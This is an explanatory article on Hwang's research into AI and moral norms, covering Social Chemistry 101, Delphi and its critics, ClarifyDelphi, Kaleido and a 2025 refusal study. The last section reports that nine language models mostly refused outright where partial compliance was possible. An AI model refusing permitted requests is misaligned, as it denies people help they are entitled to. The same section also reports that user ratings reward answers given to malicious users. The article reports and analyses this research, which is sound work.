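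On this evidence, scale has probably made ATOMIC 2020 unnecessary as a store of ordinary facts for large text models. But people can inspect and correct a triple in a graph much more easily than a fact inside a neural network. The graph may also help where models have less to learn from, as with the images in *MMCOMET*. A stronger test would compare how the best current models do on the same problems with the graph, without it, and with facts they generated themselves.

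## What did she contribute to work on moral norms and values?

Hwang co-authored several datasets and models about social norms. The best known is Delphi, a model that predicts moral judgements. She did this work in the same years as ATOMIC 2020, which covers what people want, feel and do next, but not whether others would approve.

### Rules of thumb

Most of this work depends on a dataset from *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), a paper on which Hwang was second of five authors. She and her colleagues collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from four sources: a Reddit forum for confessions, another where people ask whether they behaved badly, a collection of short everyday stories, and the *Dear Abby* advice column. Crowd workers then wrote one to five rules of thumb for each situation. These are short sentences that judge an action, such as "It is rude to run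 a blender at 5am".

Workers had to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as they would to a five-year-old. Each rule had to make sense on its own and apply to more than one situation, so a rule about sharing macaroni cheese with your younger brother was too specific. The rules for one situation can conflict. Example rules for "Punching a friend who stole from me" include that it is unacceptable to injure a person and that it is OK to want revenge.

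The workers wrote 292,000 rules and labelled them with 12 attributes, including whom the rule is meant for, how many people would probably agree with it, whether the action is legal, and how much social pressure people feel about it. The separate labels matter because moral judgment and social pressure do not always match. Workers marked some actions as bad but entirely up to the individual, and others as morally neutral but under strong pressure. Forbes and colleagues also trained language models to write rules for new situations with requested attributes. The models' success varied by attribute, with F-scores from 0.28 to 0.91.

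The rules reflect English-speaking North America, and the public dataset omits details about its labellers. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) reused 400 rules, each labelled by 50 people, and its researchers had to ask the dataset's creators for the labellers' gender, age and income.

Hwang was third of five authors on *Moral Stories* (2020), for which crowd workers expanded rules from this dataset into seven-sentence stories. Each story has a norm, a situation, an intention, a moral and an immoral way of achieving that intention, and the consequence of each. For example, if the norm is about leaving tips, the intention might be to pay for a meal, which the character can do with or without tipping.

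### Delphi

Hwang was second of 15 authors on the main Delphi paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang et al., 2021). The team combined five existing datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements, about 87% of which come from *Social Chemistry 101*. The total is large partly because the team reused judgements in several forms, for example by turning an action into a question, adding the situation around it, or reversing a rule to make a false one.

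They trained Delphi on this collection, starting from an 11-billion-parameter language model that already had extra training on commonsense questions. A user can enter an action, a question or a moral statement. For an action, Delphi returns one of three labels (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". For a statement such as "women cannot be scientists", it returns a judgment of agreement or disagreement and a short phrase such as "no, women can".

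Small changes in wording can change Delphi's answer, as they should. Delphi labels "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as OK, and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong. The team wrote 259 examples of this kind, adding or changing context step by step. Delphi got 88.7% right, and GPT-3 got 75.4% with the better of its prompts.

On examples held back from the Norm Bank, the scores were:

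| Task | Delphi | GPT-3 with 30 examples | GPT-3 with no examples | Always choosing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label an action good, discretionary or bad | 80.4% | 49.9% | 41.7% | 40.6% |
| Label an action bad or not bad | 93.5% | 68.9% | 52.3% | 66.1% |
| Agree or disagree with a statement | 98.0% | 82.2% | 68.1% | 50.0% |
| Give an answer that human judges accept | 92.8% | 82.8% | – | – |

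Jiang and colleagues' headline comparison, 92.8% for Delphi against 60.2% for GPT-3 without examples, overstates the gap because the two figures measure different things. Delphi's figure is how often people accepted its wording, while GPT-3's is its average score on the two tasks with only two labels. When people judged the wording of both models, GPT-3 with 30 examples came within ten points of Delphi. Delphi had also trained on judgements from the same sources as the test. The results show that training on moral judgements helped in 2021, but not whether a current model would need it.

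According to the Delphi paper's contribution statement, Hwang worked with Liwei Jiang and others on Delphi's design and development and advised on compiling the Norm Bank. She and Jiang evaluated Delphi and its applications, and she also helped write the paper.

### The public demonstration and its errors

Ai2 put Delphi online in 2021, and the public had sent it more than four million queries by the time the team revised the paper in 2022. The website carried a warning not to use the answers as advice for humans.

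The revised paper documents serious errors in Delphi's answers. Delphi labelled "performing genocide" wrong, but okay "if it creates jobs". It labelled torturing a cat cruel "in secret" but okay "if others don't see it", and practising drums okay at 12:15pm but rude at 12:30pm. It also labelled eating with your left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it offensive.

The team tested Delphi for bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups in sentences such as "women have the right to equal pay". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of the sentences overall, but 6.1% of those about socio-economic groups, such as poor or homeless people. The wording was part of the problem, since "have the right" can be read as a description of the world as it is. When the sentences said "should have the right" instead, the overall rate fell to 0.19%.

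The team then selected 78,131 queries from the demonstration, most of them about gender, race or other identities, and paid people to correct Delphi's answers. Delphi+, a new version trained on these corrections, disagreed with 0.68% of the original sentences, about half as many as Delphi had.

### The objections of Talat and colleagues

Delphi's strongest critics, Talat, Blix and colleagues, objected in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) to the whole idea of training a model on crowd judgements to give moral verdicts, so more accurate answers wouldn't satisfy them.

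Talat and colleagues mainly objected to the claim that Delphi is descriptive, meaning that it models what people think is right without saying what is right. They accepted that a collection of judgements can describe opinion, but argued that once a program answers a new question with "it's wrong", it is telling the user how to behave.

Talat and colleagues also objected to averaging people's moral judgements. In a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, the average of many guesses at an ox's weight came very close to the true weight. Someone can check the weight of an ox, but they considered it a category error to treat morality the same way. Majorities in parts of Europe hold prejudices against Roma people, and many Americans once accepted slavery. Societies change such views through argument, and nobody can argue with Delphi. It also can't take responsibility for a verdict, and the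 crowd workers behind it neither know nor control how the model uses their judgements.

Two further objections were more practical. Some of the judgements weren't moral, such as Delphi's answer that drinking soy milk is bad if you're allergic to soy. Talat and colleagues also doubted that machines need moral reasoning to be safe, since a seat belt protects people without it.

### The replies

Talat and colleagues had complained that the original paper came almost entirely from computer scientists. The philosopher Regina Rini joined as an author for the revised version, which also added a section of replies.

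Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi's descriptive aim to that of the World Values Survey, which has recorded people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. The comparison is weak because a survey shows how many people hold a view and where they live, while Delphi gives a single verdict. *Social Chemistry 101* included labels estimating how many people would agree with each judgement, but the team didn't use them to train Delphi. An answer such as "most Americans would probably call this rude" would have fitted the descriptive aim better.

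Jiang and colleagues also answered Talat and colleagues' argument that a collection of conflicting judgements can't produce a consistent set of prescriptions. They replied that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions. In the method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, a philosopher adjusts particular judgements and general principles until they fit together. This is a good defence of starting with ordinary opinions, but a weaker defence of Delphi, which, as the team acknowledged, has no such process of adjustment.

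Jiang and colleagues took no position on whether moral truths exist. If they do, the researchers suggested, averaging many people's judgements might approach them, as averaging guesses does for the number of marbles in a jar. But averaging removes errors only when people err in different directions, and Jiang and colleagues warned that crowd workers share prejudices. They therefore wanted to combine crowd judgements with principles of justice imposed from above, and they saw Delphi+ as a first step.

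Hwang and her co-authors agreed that nobody should use Delphi as a moral authority, and they supported regulation to prevent misuse. But they also proposed building it into other systems. In one experiment, Delphi scored possible next sentences for a story-writing model and selected the more acceptable ones. Used this way, its judgements would affect what people read even if nobody had asked for moral advice, which leaves open the question of who is responsible for those judgements. A version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

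### Asking for the missing context

Many of Delphi's verdicts depend on details that the user leaves out. Offering someone a cup of coffee is usually kind, but not if the person is a toddler. So in *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained a model to ask about such details. They were interested in defeasible judgements, which further context can weaken or overturn. Hwang was the second of seven authors.

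The model first learned from about 33,000 questions that crowd workers had written about everyday situations. It then practised as follows:

1. It writes a question, such as "Who did you offer it to?"
2. A second model imagines two answers, one that supports the usual judgement ("a colleague") and one that weakens it ("a toddler").
3. A program adds each answer to the situation, and Delphi gives the probability that each version is bad, OK or good.
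4. The question earns a reward according to how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical.

"When did you offer it?" would earn little, because the time of day hardly affects whether the offer is kind.

The team tested ClarifyDelphi on 500 situations. People read each question and tried to think of one answer that would support their own judgement and another that would reverse it. ClarifyDelphi scored 0.44 out of 1 for questions that allowed both. The next best method, which always produced a "why" question, scored 0.37, and ClarifyDelphi without the reward training scored 0.34.

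Another method generated many questions and chose the one with the largest divergence. Answers to its questions reversed Delphi's verdict more often than answers to ClarifyDelphi's did (33% against 25%), but it scored only 0.35 in human ratings. A question can therefore change Delphi's verdict without mattering much to a person. ClarifyDelphi gives Delphi better information, but the user still gets Delphi's verdict.

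### Several values at once

People who know all the details of a case can still disagree about it because they care about different things. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which lists Hwang third of 13 authors, presents a model called Kaleido based on value pluralism, the view that several values can bear on one case and conflict without reducing to a single one. Pluralism differs from relativism, which holds that no moral system is more correct than another. Kaleido lists the values, rights and duties that bear on a case and labels whether each supports the action, opposes it or could do either depending on context. If someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, for example, honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it.

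Sorensen and colleagues filtered 1.3 million situations from the public's queries to Delphi down to 31,000, and used GPT-4 to generate 218,000 values, rights and duties for them. People checked a tenth of these, and all three checkers approved 91% of those items. The team then trained Kaleido on GPT-4's output. The full system generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties for a situation, then drops those it rates as irrelevant and removes near-duplicates.

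In direct comparisons on 200 situations, people preferred the lists from Kaleido's largest version to GPT-4's 58.3% of the time. They favored its coverage in 71.1% of comparisons and its accuracy in 62.5%. Its lists were longer, averaging 8.3 items to GPT-4's 7.0, which explains some of this preference. A smaller version limited to five items won only 39% of the time. Kaleido's relevance scores also correlated weakly with people's, at 0.25 to 0.31.

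Kaleido can also give an overall verdict on an action *a*:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

For each value, right or duty *v*, Kaleido multiplies its relevance, R(v|a), by how far it supports or opposes the action, V(v|a), and adds up the results. Users can see what each value contributed and can set any of them to zero. On judgements from *Social Chemistry 101*, this method was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 78.0% for Delphi. Delphi had trained on such judgements and Kaleido had not, but the gap also suggests that a good list of values isn't enough to determine how much each should count.

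Kaleido partly addresses the objection to averaging, because it shows a conflict that Delphi would reduce to one verdict. But the values now come from GPT-4, so it is still unclear whose values they are. The team asked 613 people from varied backgrounds whether they agreed with the items and found no significant differences between groups, but all of them lived in the United States. Such a system also risks false balance if it generates a reason in favour of something terrible. Kaleido produced no such reasons in 20 clear-cut cases that the team wrote to test for this.

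### What people want from a refusal

Zheng and colleagues' 2025 study of refusals deals with the practical moral decision of how a chatbot should respond to a request that might be harmful. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a light-hearted book, or might want to adapt the jokes to offend people.

Participants preferred full compliance even when their assigned motive was malicious, and partial compliance came second. The ratings depended most on whether the answer matched what the participant expected.

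The team also found that nine language models rarely used partial compliance and usually refused outright or with an explanation. Six reward models, which score answers during training, also rated partial compliance lower than people did. Zheng and colleagues recommended paying more attention to how a chatbot refuses. But a company that trained a chatbot only on ratings like those in the study would teach it to help malicious users, because those users also liked getting what they asked for. This is a practical example of the problem Talat and colleagues raised about Delphi, since what most people prefer is a poor guide to what the chatbot should do.
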